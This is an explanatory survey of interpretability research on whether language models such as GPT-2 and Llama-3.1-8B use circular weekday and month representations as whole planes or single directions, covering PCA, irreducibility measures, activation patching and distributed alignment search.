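# Whether circular representations in language models carry computation as whole subspaces or as single directions

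## Circles, planes and directions in a model's activations

A language model represents each value of a repeating concept, such as a day of the week, as a long list of numbers. The representation is circular if those lists, plotted as points in a suitable plane, lie around a loop in order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such loops for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model from 2023. The finding drew attention because much research on the inside of language models had assumed that each concept has a single direction, and a circle needs two dimensions. It also raised the harder question of whether the model uses the circle.

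### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which start by giving each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used repeatedly in this research. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

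Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", attention can copy something about "Monday" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It takes many weighted sums of the activation's entries, one for each of its neurons, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and turns the results back into a vector of the original length. Neither part overwrites the activation. Both add to it, so that for the first layer

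h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁

where h₀ is the vector that enters the layer, a₁ is the attention output and m₁ is the MLP output, which the MLP computes from h₀ + a₁. Later layers repeat the step. Unrolling the sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, shows that the activation at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far.

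This running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

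### Projection and principal components

A direction is a vector u of length one. Projecting an activation h onto u means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products, which gives a single number, u·h, called the activation's component along u. Two perpendicular directions, u and v, define a plane, and projecting h onto it gives a pair of numbers, (u·h, v·h), that can be plotted as a point. The plot omits any part of h that is perpendicular to both directions. A plane is a two-dimensional subspace, and a subspace consists of all weighted sums of a few directions.

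The model performs projections too. The weighted sum at an MLP neuron is the activation's component along that neuron's weight vector, up to a scale factor. No single entry of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that acts on it to match, and get the same outputs. Someone looking for the days of the week therefore has to search for the right directions rather than expect to find them in a particular entry.

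Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average from a collection of activations, then finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Barez and colleagues trace this use of PCA back to Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence.

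Weekday circles can lie outside the top two principal components. Engels and colleagues usually found theirs in the second and third, because the first measured a kind of intensity. This intensity appears in the plot as the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's token. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance in the first component. The days formed a ring in the plane of the second and third, where differences between days accounted for 96% of the variance. The ranking could have been different with prompts that never mentioned a time, because PCA orders directions by how much the chosen activations vary along them. A direction's rank need not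 match how much it affects the output.

### The week as seven points

In an idealised week, with Monday to Sunday numbered 0 to 6, day k sits at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), the formula that Engels and colleagues fit to weekday activations. Each day is then 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the day before. The spacing in real models is slightly less even. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of between 44.3 and 59.8 degrees.

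| Day | k | First axis (cosine) | Second axis (sine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If a later layer could read only the first axis, it could identify Monday but could not tell Tuesday from Sunday (both 0.62), Wednesday from Saturday (both −0.22) or Thursday from Friday (both −0.90).

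Tilting the axis separates the days that coincide, unless the new axis lies at a multiple of 25.7 degrees from the first. If the tilt is half of 25.7 degrees, for example, Monday falls at 0.97, Tuesday at 0.78, Sunday at 0.43, Wednesday at 0, Saturday at −0.43, Thursday at −0.78 and Friday at −0.97. All seven values differ, but Sunday is now between Tuesday and Wednesday. No tilt puts the days in order, because the values fall along one half of the circle and rise along the other, so days from the two halves are mixed together on the line.

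The loss matters for arithmetic. On the tilted line, moving one day later changes the number by −0.19 from Monday, −0.78 from Tuesday and +0.54 from Friday. In the plane, moving one day later is always a rotation of 51.4 degrees. The rotation takes a point (x, y) to (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y), so each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

A line can store which day it is, and a plane can also store the days' cyclic order. That would make a plane convenient for calendar arithmetic, but it doesn't establish that any model computes with one. An MLP is nonlinear, so in principle it could map seven distinct values on a line to the seven correct answers, as a lookup table would.

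### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption that circles put under strain is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic paper that made the idea popular, calls a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". A feature here is a property of the input that the model encodes, such as being written in French. A recent formal version, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), writes the activation for an input x as

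f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a fixed direction, and each z measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. For any one input, only a few of the M strengths are nonzero.

Engels and colleagues separate two claims within the hypothesis and dispute only the first. The first claim is that features are one-dimensional, meaning that each contributes a strength times a fixed direction. The second is that activations are sparse sums of features. A circle challenges the first claim because a weekday on a circle contributes a point in a plane. That point has two coordinates, related by x² + y² = 1, and no single strength can replace both. The second claim can still hold, since an activation may be a sum of a few terms even if some of those terms are points in planes.

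Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linear features combine by addition, and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger. Olah thought linearity was much the more fundamental idea. If it were false, researchers would have to reopen basic questions about how to interpret a model's weights, whereas most existing work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change.

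How strongly a circle counts against the first claim depends on how general that claim is. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. They list the circular representation of weekdays among the counterexamples to the strong version. It doesn't contradict the weak version, which is nearly impossible to refute.

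One reply even to the strong version is Olah's observation that every point of a circular feature lies on a ray from the centre and that each ray has a fixed meaning. A test for one property chosen in advance will therefore still find a direction. Among the seven points, Tuesday scores 1 along its own direction, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday without error. Seven such detectors, one per day, would all work, and they would treat the circle as seven single directions.

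A list of seven features and their meanings would not predict that the days of the week lie in calendar order around their circle. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes this order its main point about the weekday circle. (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions.) The post argues that related words could easily share a subspace, but that it is surprising to find the days in calendar order within it.

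### Why a picture cannot settle the matter

However, the order of the months could come from which words appear together in text, without any calendar arithmetic. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, cut Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk, with one column per word. When they ran PCA on the twelve month columns, the months formed a circle, with no neural network involved. The circle also appeared when they trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the word lists. Every feature in this setup is one-dimensional by construction, since a word is either present or absent, yet the twelve month directions lie on a circle.

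In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the number of months between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that, for evenly spaced values on a cycle, this symmetry alone makes the principal components of simple word vectors cosines and sines, which together trace a circle. These vectors record only which words occur together and pass through no network layers. The circle persisted even when the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, because many other words also vary with the season.

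Each cosine is paired with a sine of equal size, so in the idealised week the variance is one half along every axis in the plane. PCA can therefore recover the plane but can't single out any axis within it, and the horizontal and vertical axes of the plot are arbitrary. The plot would look the same even if later layers relied on two or three particular directions in the plane.

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it does calendar arithmetic only about as well as random guessing. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 correctly, where guessing among the seven days would average 7. On months it answered 10 of 144 correctly, where guessing would average 12. The circles may still help GPT-2 with other predictions.

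The open question is how later layers use the circle, if they use it at all. They might treat it as one two-dimensional variable, as several separate directions, or as a set of seven discrete states. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which runs from the input to the activation, from its use, which runs from the activation to the output. A plot of activations is evidence only about formation. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, which does the arithmetic fairly well, has the circles but adds days and months as ordinary base-10 numbers. To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

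## What each answer claims and what would tell them apart

Which change to make depends on what the later layers might be doing with the circle. Most proposals fit one of four hypotheses. To compare them, write the activation at the day's token as

h = r + x·u + y·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions that span the circle's plane, x and y are the activation's components along them, and r is everything outside the plane. The hypotheses differ in how the model's answer depends on x and y.

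### Four hypotheses

Under the joint-reading hypothesis, later layers need x and y together. They might use the angle around the circle, which neither coordinate determines alone, or rotate the point to get a later day.

Under the separate-axes hypothesis, two particular directions in the plane have different functions, so some later neurons read only x and others only y. In the idealised week, y is positive from Tuesday to Thursday and negative from Friday to Sunday, so a neuron could use y alone to tell midweek from the weekend.

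If the model instead has one direction per day, it uses the circle as seven detectors, each of which responds when the activation reaches far enough in its day's direction. A point between two days then has no meaning of its own. *Spokes, not a Ring* reports results that favour this account, and describes the weekday circle as "seven discrete spokes rather than a continuous ring".

The circle may also be present but unused at this step. In that case, the model's answer depends on r or on activations at other positions, and no change to x or y would affect it.

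The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for the idealised week. The first two columns show predictions for moving the activation towards Thursday on the prompt "Two days from Monday is". The answer to this prompt is Wednesday, and with Thursday in place of Monday it would be Saturday. The last two columns cover all seven days. Removing an axis means setting that coordinate to its average, which is zero here.

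| Hypothesis | Set the whole plane to Thursday's point | Set only the first axis to Thursday's value | Remove the first axis | Remove both axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | Saturday | Split between Saturday and Sunday | Tuesday to Thursday become alike, and so do Friday to Sunday | The answer no longer depends on the day |
| Separate axes | Saturday | Neurons on the first axis respond as for Thursday, the rest as for Monday | Only the jobs that use the first axis fail | The answer no longer depends on the day |
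| One direction per day | Saturday | The Thursday and Friday detectors tie | Wednesday and Saturday survive, the other days do not | No detector responds |
| Unused circle | Wednesday | Wednesday | No change | No change |

The entries follow from the coordinates. Changing only x from Monday's 1.00 to Thursday's −0.90 puts the point at (−0.90, 0), exactly halfway in angle between Thursday and Friday. With the first axis removed, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all lie straight up from the centre, at 90 degrees. A layer that reads the angle can't distinguish them and would treat all three as close to Wednesday, whose original angle is 103 degrees. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 also depends on distance from the centre. Wednesday still scores 0.95 on its own direction, but Tuesday scores 0.61 on its own and 0.76 on Wednesday's, so no detector responds to Tuesday.

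Three of the four rows have the same entry in the first column. Swapping the whole plane is the most obvious experiment, but success rules out only the possibility that the circle is unused. Changing one axis at a time is more informative, although joint reading and seven detectors can still predict similar results. To separate those two, a researcher has to slide the activation gradually from one day to the next and see whether the output shifts smoothly or jumps. A result of "no change" is also ambiguous because the model may keep a second copy of the day outside the plane, so these experiments need controls.

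Both hypotheses can hold in the same model, because each is a claim about a particular layer, token position and task. For example, one layer could rotate the point around the circle while another has a detector for Sunday.

### Irreducible features as a matter of statistics

Engels and colleagues wanted to search models for multi-dimensional features automatically, without first knowing what a model does with each one. They therefore based their main definition only on how activations vary over a body of text.

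They define a feature as a function f that assigns a vector to some of the model's possible inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. It is reducible if some rotation and shift can divide the vector's entries into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. Under the first, called separability, the probabilities multiply:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Knowing a then gives no information about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. The two always come together, but if latitude gives no information about longitude, there is little reason to treat a position as one two-dimensional feature. (For real places, this independence holds only roughly.) The pair would stay reducible even if a model stored positions along north-east and north-west axes, because the definition allows one to rotate the axes back.

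The second condition makes the feature a mixture:

p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

The factor δ(b) means that b is exactly zero for a share w of the inputs, so the feature uses only a on those inputs. The two parts of the mixture must not overlap. An example is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and only one breed's component is nonzero at a time.

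Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced both with graded scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A low score means that some choice of axes makes the two parts nearly independent. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

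where the maximum runs over all vectors v and constants c. In a plane, this amounts to looking for the line with the largest share of points close to it. "Close" means within a fraction ε of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line, and the weekday test used ε = 0.1. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, illustrates the index with a supposed two-dimensional feature that mostly uses one direction for 60% of tokens and another for the remaining 40%. The line along the first direction catches the 60%, and the index is about 0.60.

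For the seven points of the idealised week, with all days equally frequent, S is 1.95 bits and M is 2/7, or about 0.29. S reaches its minimum at rotations where one axis has only four distinct values, as the cosine axis does. M is 2/7 because no line passes close to more than two of the points. By comparison, *Notes on Geometry Papers* reports that most features in GPT-2 score below 0.2 on S and above 0.4 on M.

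Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions from GPT-2 by the product of S and 1 − M. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the two scores put days 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

The strict definition and the graded one can disagree about seven exact points, one for each day of the week. The strict definition's mixture formula, read literally, makes the points reducible, because a line through just two of them, Thursday and Friday, holds two sevenths of the probability. The graded index, however, treats them as hard to split.

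A more serious limitation, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge, is that the definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". S and M depend only on where the points lie, so they are the same whether later layers read the plane jointly, contain seven detectors or don't use the circle at all. For example, GPT-2's weekday circle ranks 9th even though the model can't do the weekday task.

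Whether two variables are statistically dependent does not determine whether a model uses them together. On the unit circle, x and y are dependent because x² + y² = 1, yet a neuron can read x alone. Latitude and longitude may be independent, but a model needs both to work out the distance between two cities.

### Irreducible features as a matter of intervention

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues set out an alternative based on what happens when one changes the activation. Let M be the rest of the model from the chosen layer onwards, and let A be the answer with the highest score. Let P be a projection that keeps only the part of an activation inside some subspace, so that I − P keeps the rest. The subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts j and k,

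A(M((I − P)h_j + P h_k)) = A(M(h_k))

In words, taking only this part of the activation from prompt k is enough to produce prompt k's answer. The two prompts must differ only in something the activation carries, such as the day in "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Thursday is". If the durations also differed, the duration would still come from prompt j, because it sits at another token.

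The whole activation space always qualifies as a representation space, so a second definition is needed. A representation space is minimal if no space of fewer dimensions also works, and a minimal space with more than one dimension counts as a multi-dimensional representation. The statistics leave open the possibility that later layers take the day from a single tilted line through the circle, since such a line could keep all seven days distinct. The definition excludes this case because the minimal space would have one dimension despite the circle. But a minimal space of two dimensions is compatible with joint reading, with separate axes and with seven detectors, because all three need both coordinates to get every day right.

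The third definition, reducibility, should separate these cases. As printed, it calls P reducible if P is the sum of two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, such that

A(M(P₁h_j) + M(P₂h_j)) = A(M(P₁h_j + P₂h_j)) for all j and k

This can't be quite what Engels and colleagues intended. The equation omits the prompt k and the part of the activation outside P. It also counts the model's baseline scores twice, because it adds two complete outputs. The most serious problem is that it requires P₁ and P₂ to be representation spaces themselves. If P is a minimal plane, no smaller space is a representation space, so P could never be reducible, however the model used it.

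A workable version would allow any perpendicular split, keep the rest of the activation in place and compare changes in the scores. With r = (I − P)h_j, it would require

M(r + P₁h_j + P₂h_j) − M(r) = [M(r + P₁h_j) − M(r)] + [M(r + P₂h_j) − M(r)]

The effect of restoring both parts must then equal the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. If no split passes this test, the later layers combine the two coordinates non-additively.

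Engels and colleagues considered this computational kind of reducibility important but did not adopt it as their main definition. Testing for it requires a chosen set of prompts, so a researcher has to know the task in advance, and they wanted to discover features without supervision. Their choice is reasonable for a search, but a high score on their indices only identifies a feature whose dimensions the model may use jointly. Separate experiments are needed to show that it does.

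### A plane has no preferred axes

The sum test can succeed for the cosine and sine axes of the weekday plane even if the model has no separate cosine and sine variables. If each answer's score is a weighted sum of x and y, the test also succeeds for every other pair of perpendicular axes, because rotating the axes and weights together leaves the scores unchanged. Rotating the point to advance the day passes the test too, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, even though rotation is the standard example of joint reading.

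A nonlinear reader, such as a neuron that computes max(0, x − 0.5), can single out an axis. In the idealised week, this neuron responds only to Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, whatever the value of y. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the effect of changing one new coordinate depends on the value of the other, so the neuron can no longer be described using a single coordinate. The neuron's weights therefore give a reason to prefer the x axis that no plot of the activations would reveal.

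Anyone who claims that single directions carry the computation therefore needs to specify which directions and justify the choice. Principal component analysis cannot justify it when the points are evenly spaced. The formula for the circle cannot either, because putting Monday at angle zero is a convention, and numbering the days from Sunday would turn both axes by 51.4 degrees. The directions of the seven days are less arbitrary, but they overlap and are not a pair of axes.

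Sometimes the task gives a reason to single out particular directions. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities to say in which quadrant one city lies relative to another, such as north-west. The correct answer depends separately on which city is farther north and which is farther east, so these two axes matter more than others. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Keeping only the coordinate subspace lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing it lowered accuracy to 22.4%, about what guessing among the four quadrants would give.

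Those ablations show that the network relies on the two coordinates, but they remove both together. To test for separate axes, one would change latitude alone and check whether only the north–south part of the answer changed.

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic responding to the weekday circles, Chris Olah also asks what distinguishes a multi-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. The rays from a circle's centre behave like one-dimensional features, but none is privileged, and counting each as a feature would give infinitely many.

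Olah thinks one could plausibly describe any multi-dimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional features that form a basis. Whether that description is natural depends partly on whether some basis is privileged and whether the representation is continuous. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature.

Continuity in the activations is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because later layers may still treat a point between two days as whichever day is nearer. An output that changes gradually as the point moves would be stronger evidence.

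The note also warns against dismissing structure outside the circle's two-dimensional plane as noise, since it may be necessary to keep neighbouring values far enough apart.

### How a circle can exist without being used

The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues found in language statistics produces more than one circle. In their derivation, the word vector for a value at angle θ has the coordinates

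(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, a₃ sin 3θ, …)

up to an overall scale. The first pair is the familiar circle. In the second pair, the point goes round twice as θ goes round once. For seven days there are three such planes and no more.

When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance and the cycle has many values, the radius of the nth circle is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

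where σ sets how slowly the fall-off happens. For a slow fall-off, the second radius is about half the first and the third about a third of it. That is why the simple circle dominates a plot. If all three radii were equal, the seven days would all be the same distance apart, like seven unrelated labels. A calendar circle and a set of separate labels are therefore two ends of a range.

This affects the predictions in the table. If an experimenter moves the first circle from Monday to Thursday, the second and third still carry Monday. If the experimenter removes the first circle instead, the other two still distinguish all seven days. An unchanged answer might then mean that later layers rely on the higher-frequency planes.

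Karkada and colleagues also explain why the month circle survives the deletion of every sentence that contains two months. In their model, a word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time of year t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. Averaged over the year, the association between two words depends only on how far apart their peaks are, which produces the cosine and sine pattern across the whole seasonal vocabulary. The deletion alters only the 12 × 12 entries for pairs of months, too few to disturb a pattern that thousands of entries support. The experiments agree: a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

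The same explanation could also account for successful probes. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can recover a value's position, such as the year of an event, from vectors with this structure. They confirmed this on word vectors trained on Wikipedia, which perform no calculation. Apollo Research similarly argues that stronger, nonlinear probes can find structure in the data that the model cannot use.

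Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a more general result in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. It covers statistics that stay the same under any finite group of symmetries, and under some continuous ones. The circle of months is the special case produced by the symmetry of a twelve-step cycle, and the symmetry of a sphere accounts for a globe-like layout of celestial objects in language models.

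Prieto and colleagues found that compression can also push a network towards circles. Their word-list network had to store 10,000 words in only 1,000 numbers. Giving related words overlapping directions saves space, because the presence of "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the circle appeared only when space was tight. With six to ten dimensions the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. These networks only reconstruct their input, so calendar arithmetic can't be the reason for the circle.

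Other circles exist because a task requires them. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there (the word "December", for example), from value-coding features, which carry a number such as the sine of an angle. Their example of value coding is a network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like a clock. The network forms circles even though no two numbers are correlated in its training data. Its accuracy was 94.0% with only the sine and cosine subspace left in place, and 3.1% with that subspace removed.

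They propose a rule for telling whether an arrangement of features comes from the data or from the task. If the arrangement matches which features occur together, it probably comes from the data, and if the inputs are uncorrelated, it probably comes from the task. The rule works for their small networks, but it can't determine the source of the weekday arrangement in a language model, because ordinary text contains both correlated day names and sentences whose next word depends on counting days.

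A circle with a statistical origin may still be used in computation, since later layers can use whatever earlier ones pass on. Karkada and colleagues believe that language models use such structure for addition. They also observed that the representation of months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the context makes clear that "May" is a month. This shows that the model refines the circle as it processes the prompt, though resolving an ambiguous word could have that effect without any arithmetic.

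## How an intervention on a subspace is built and scored

An experimenter who changes the circle has to choose which prompts to use, where in the model to intervene, which subspace to change, what to put there, what to do with the rest of the activation, and how to score the result. Two experiments on the same circle can give different results because they differ in just one of these choices.

### Choosing the prompts, the layer and the token

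Most designs are forms of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on an original prompt and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. If they differ only in the day, the experiment can locate where the model represents the day, but not the part of the model that recognises a question about days.

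Changing two things at once can be more informative than changing one, provided each hypothesis predicts a different answer. In one example from Feucht and colleagues, the original prompt asks for two months after April (June) and the source prompt asks for six months after October (April). If the patch transfers only the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October. If it transfers only the number of months, the model should answer October, six months after April. If it transfers the finished answer, the model should answer April. If the source prompt had asked for two months after October, an answer of December could have meant that the patch transferred either the starting month or the finished answer.

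Researchers usually choose a layer and token by first patching whole activations. Feucht and colleagues did this for 4,096 pairs of weekday prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching at the day's token stopped working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention had copied the day to the last token by then. Changing the circle at the day's token in layer 20 would therefore have no effect, regardless of how the model used it earlier.

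The layer of the intervention also determines how much later computation can be observed. Gupta and colleagues intervene at layer 2 and measure the effect at layer 28 and in the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at layer 28, close to the output. It also groups activations by the correct answer, so its circle represents the day the model is about to name, whereas the circle at the day's token represents the day in the question.

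### Finding the subspace

The simplest choice is the plane of the top two principal components, but the weekday circle often lies elsewhere. Engels and colleagues therefore keep the top five and train a circular probe, a linear map P from those five components to the day's point on an ideal circle. They choose the P that minimises

Σ ‖P W h − (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)‖²

where W extracts the five components from the activation h, k is the day's number and the sum runs over the prompts. The restriction to five components limits overfitting. With 49 weekday prompts and thousands of entries per activation, an unrestricted linear map could fit almost any labelling.

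With only seven days, a linear map from even five components has a lot of freedom to fit. If the components varied only with the day, the best map would explain, on average, five sixths of the variance of a circle with the days in random order. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of calendar order unless the researcher also fits shuffled orders for comparison.

Engels and colleagues also use a plane found without using the task. They group the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align. They then reconstruct each activation from one group alone and find the plane by applying principal component analysis to these reconstructions. They still need a probe to determine which point in the plane stands for which day.

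### Distributed alignment search

A probe finds a subspace from which one can read the day. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead looks for a subspace where a change has the predicted effect on the output.

Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. Patching the subspace that they span replaces the original activation h_o with

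h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_c is the activation from the source prompt. Rᵀh_c lists the source activation's k components in the subspace, and Rᵀh_o lists the original's. Multiplying the difference by R turns it into a change to the full activation, and everything perpendicular to the subspace stays as it was. In the idealised week, patching Thursday into Monday adds −1.90 along the first axis and 0.43 along the second. If R has only one column, the formula changes a single direction.

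DAS also needs a causal hypothesis, written as a small program with named variables such as "starting month" and "number of months". It then searches for the R that minimises

Σ CrossEntropy( N_{R←c}(o), A_{V←c}(o) )

summed over pairs of prompts. N_{R←c}(o) is the model's output on the original prompt o after the patch from source prompt c. A_{V←c}(o) is the program's answer on o when variable V takes its value from c. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. In the example with April and October, if V is the starting month, the loss falls as the model puts more probability on December. Training adjusts R by gradient descent and leaves the model's own weights alone.

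Geiger and colleagues use a toy network to show why the search should cover all directions, not just individual neurons. The network computes "p and q" with two neurons, whose values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose p is false and q is true. If the first neuron stored p, copying its value from a run where both inputs are true would change the output to true. The output stays false because p is spread over both neurons. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives a direction that stores only p, and copying the value along that direction changes the output to true.

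The usual score for DAS is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the program predicts. Feucht and colleagues train on 3,584 pairs and compute IIA on 512 others. For weekdays, they try one to eight dimensions and report the best-scoring number, which across their tasks is usually the largest they tried. In the original method, the researcher searches for the number of dimensions by hand, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it during training.

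The average activations for seven days can differ in at most six dimensions, so an eight-dimensional subspace can contain the familiar circle and both higher-frequency planes. A high IIA for that subspace therefore doesn't show that the circle itself carries the information about the day.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether a learned subspace splits into parts. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. DAS found a subspace for "the first pair is equal". They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at 50–51%, the level of guessing, so the subspace represented whether the first pair was equal but not the identity of its first object.

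The same test gave the opposite result in BERT, a language model from 2018, after training on sentence pairs where one word replaces another. A subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies the other contained a smaller subspace for the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97–98%. Both original subspaces had scored close to 100%, so the two cases could not be told apart by the score for the whole subspace. The equivalent test for weekdays would be to search the plane for a line that carries a simpler variable, such as midweek or weekend.

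### Changing the subspace and handling the rest

The studies of circles differ both in the new value they insert and in what they do with the rest of the activation.

| Experiment | New value | Rest of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, circle replacement | The target day's point on an ideal circle | Set to its average over all prompts |
| Feucht and colleagues, patching | The source activation's components in the subspace | Unchanged |
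| Feucht and colleagues, steering | The target number's angle, with the radius multiplied by 10 | Unchanged |
| Gupta and colleagues, steering | A shift along a curve through the seven day averages | Nothing added beyond the shift |
| Wurgaft and colleagues, steering | A point on a curve through the averages for each answer | Replaced as well |

Engels and colleagues replace the rest of the activation with an average over many activations, because a second copy of the day there could interfere with the new value. This leaves no other information about the day at that token, so a correct answer has to come from the plane. But the average may be unlike anything the model normally produces, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

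Leaving the rest unchanged sets a harder test, because the new value has to override any other copy.

Gupta and colleagues change the activation by

h = h_o + σ(u) − c_s

where σ(u) is a point on the curve and c_s is the average activation for the original day. This keeps whatever is specific to the sentence. When σ(u) reaches another day's average, the change equals the full difference between the two averages. The curve runs through the whole activation space, so the shift also moves the day's components outside the main plane.

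Wurgaft and colleagues replace the entire activation with a point on the curve. Their curve lies in a 64-dimensional space of principal components, so an effect on the answer can't be attributed to the plane alone.

Feucht and colleagues steer Fourier features, which encode a number n as the cosine and sine of 2πn/T for some period T. They read the coordinates x and y from the activation, calculate the radius √(x² + y²), and move the point to the target number's angle at ten times that radius. They think the larger radius may be necessary because these features alone do not fully override the later computation.

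To remove a subspace, researchers set an activation's components in it to zero or to their average. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning in an activation. A circle representing the days of the week need not be centred on zero, so zeroing the activation's coordinates in the circle's subspace can leave it closer to some days than to others.

### Sufficiency and necessity

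Replacing the circle and averaging everything else tests sufficiency, meaning whether the plane alone can produce the right answer. To test necessity, the circle is removed and everything else is kept, which shows whether the model can answer without it. Both conclusions apply only to the cases tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that removal is evidence of necessity for the prompts in the test, and steering is evidence of sufficiency in a given context.

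Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If the answer needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one to a damaged run doesn't help. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one repairs the answer, but removing only one does no harm.

If a circle has a backup copy elsewhere in the model, removing the circle can make it look unused. *Many Are My Names* (2026) relies on steering for this reason. In a preliminary check, removing a single sparse-autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour connected to it. Other features could carry the same information, and the model could recover it from other tokens.

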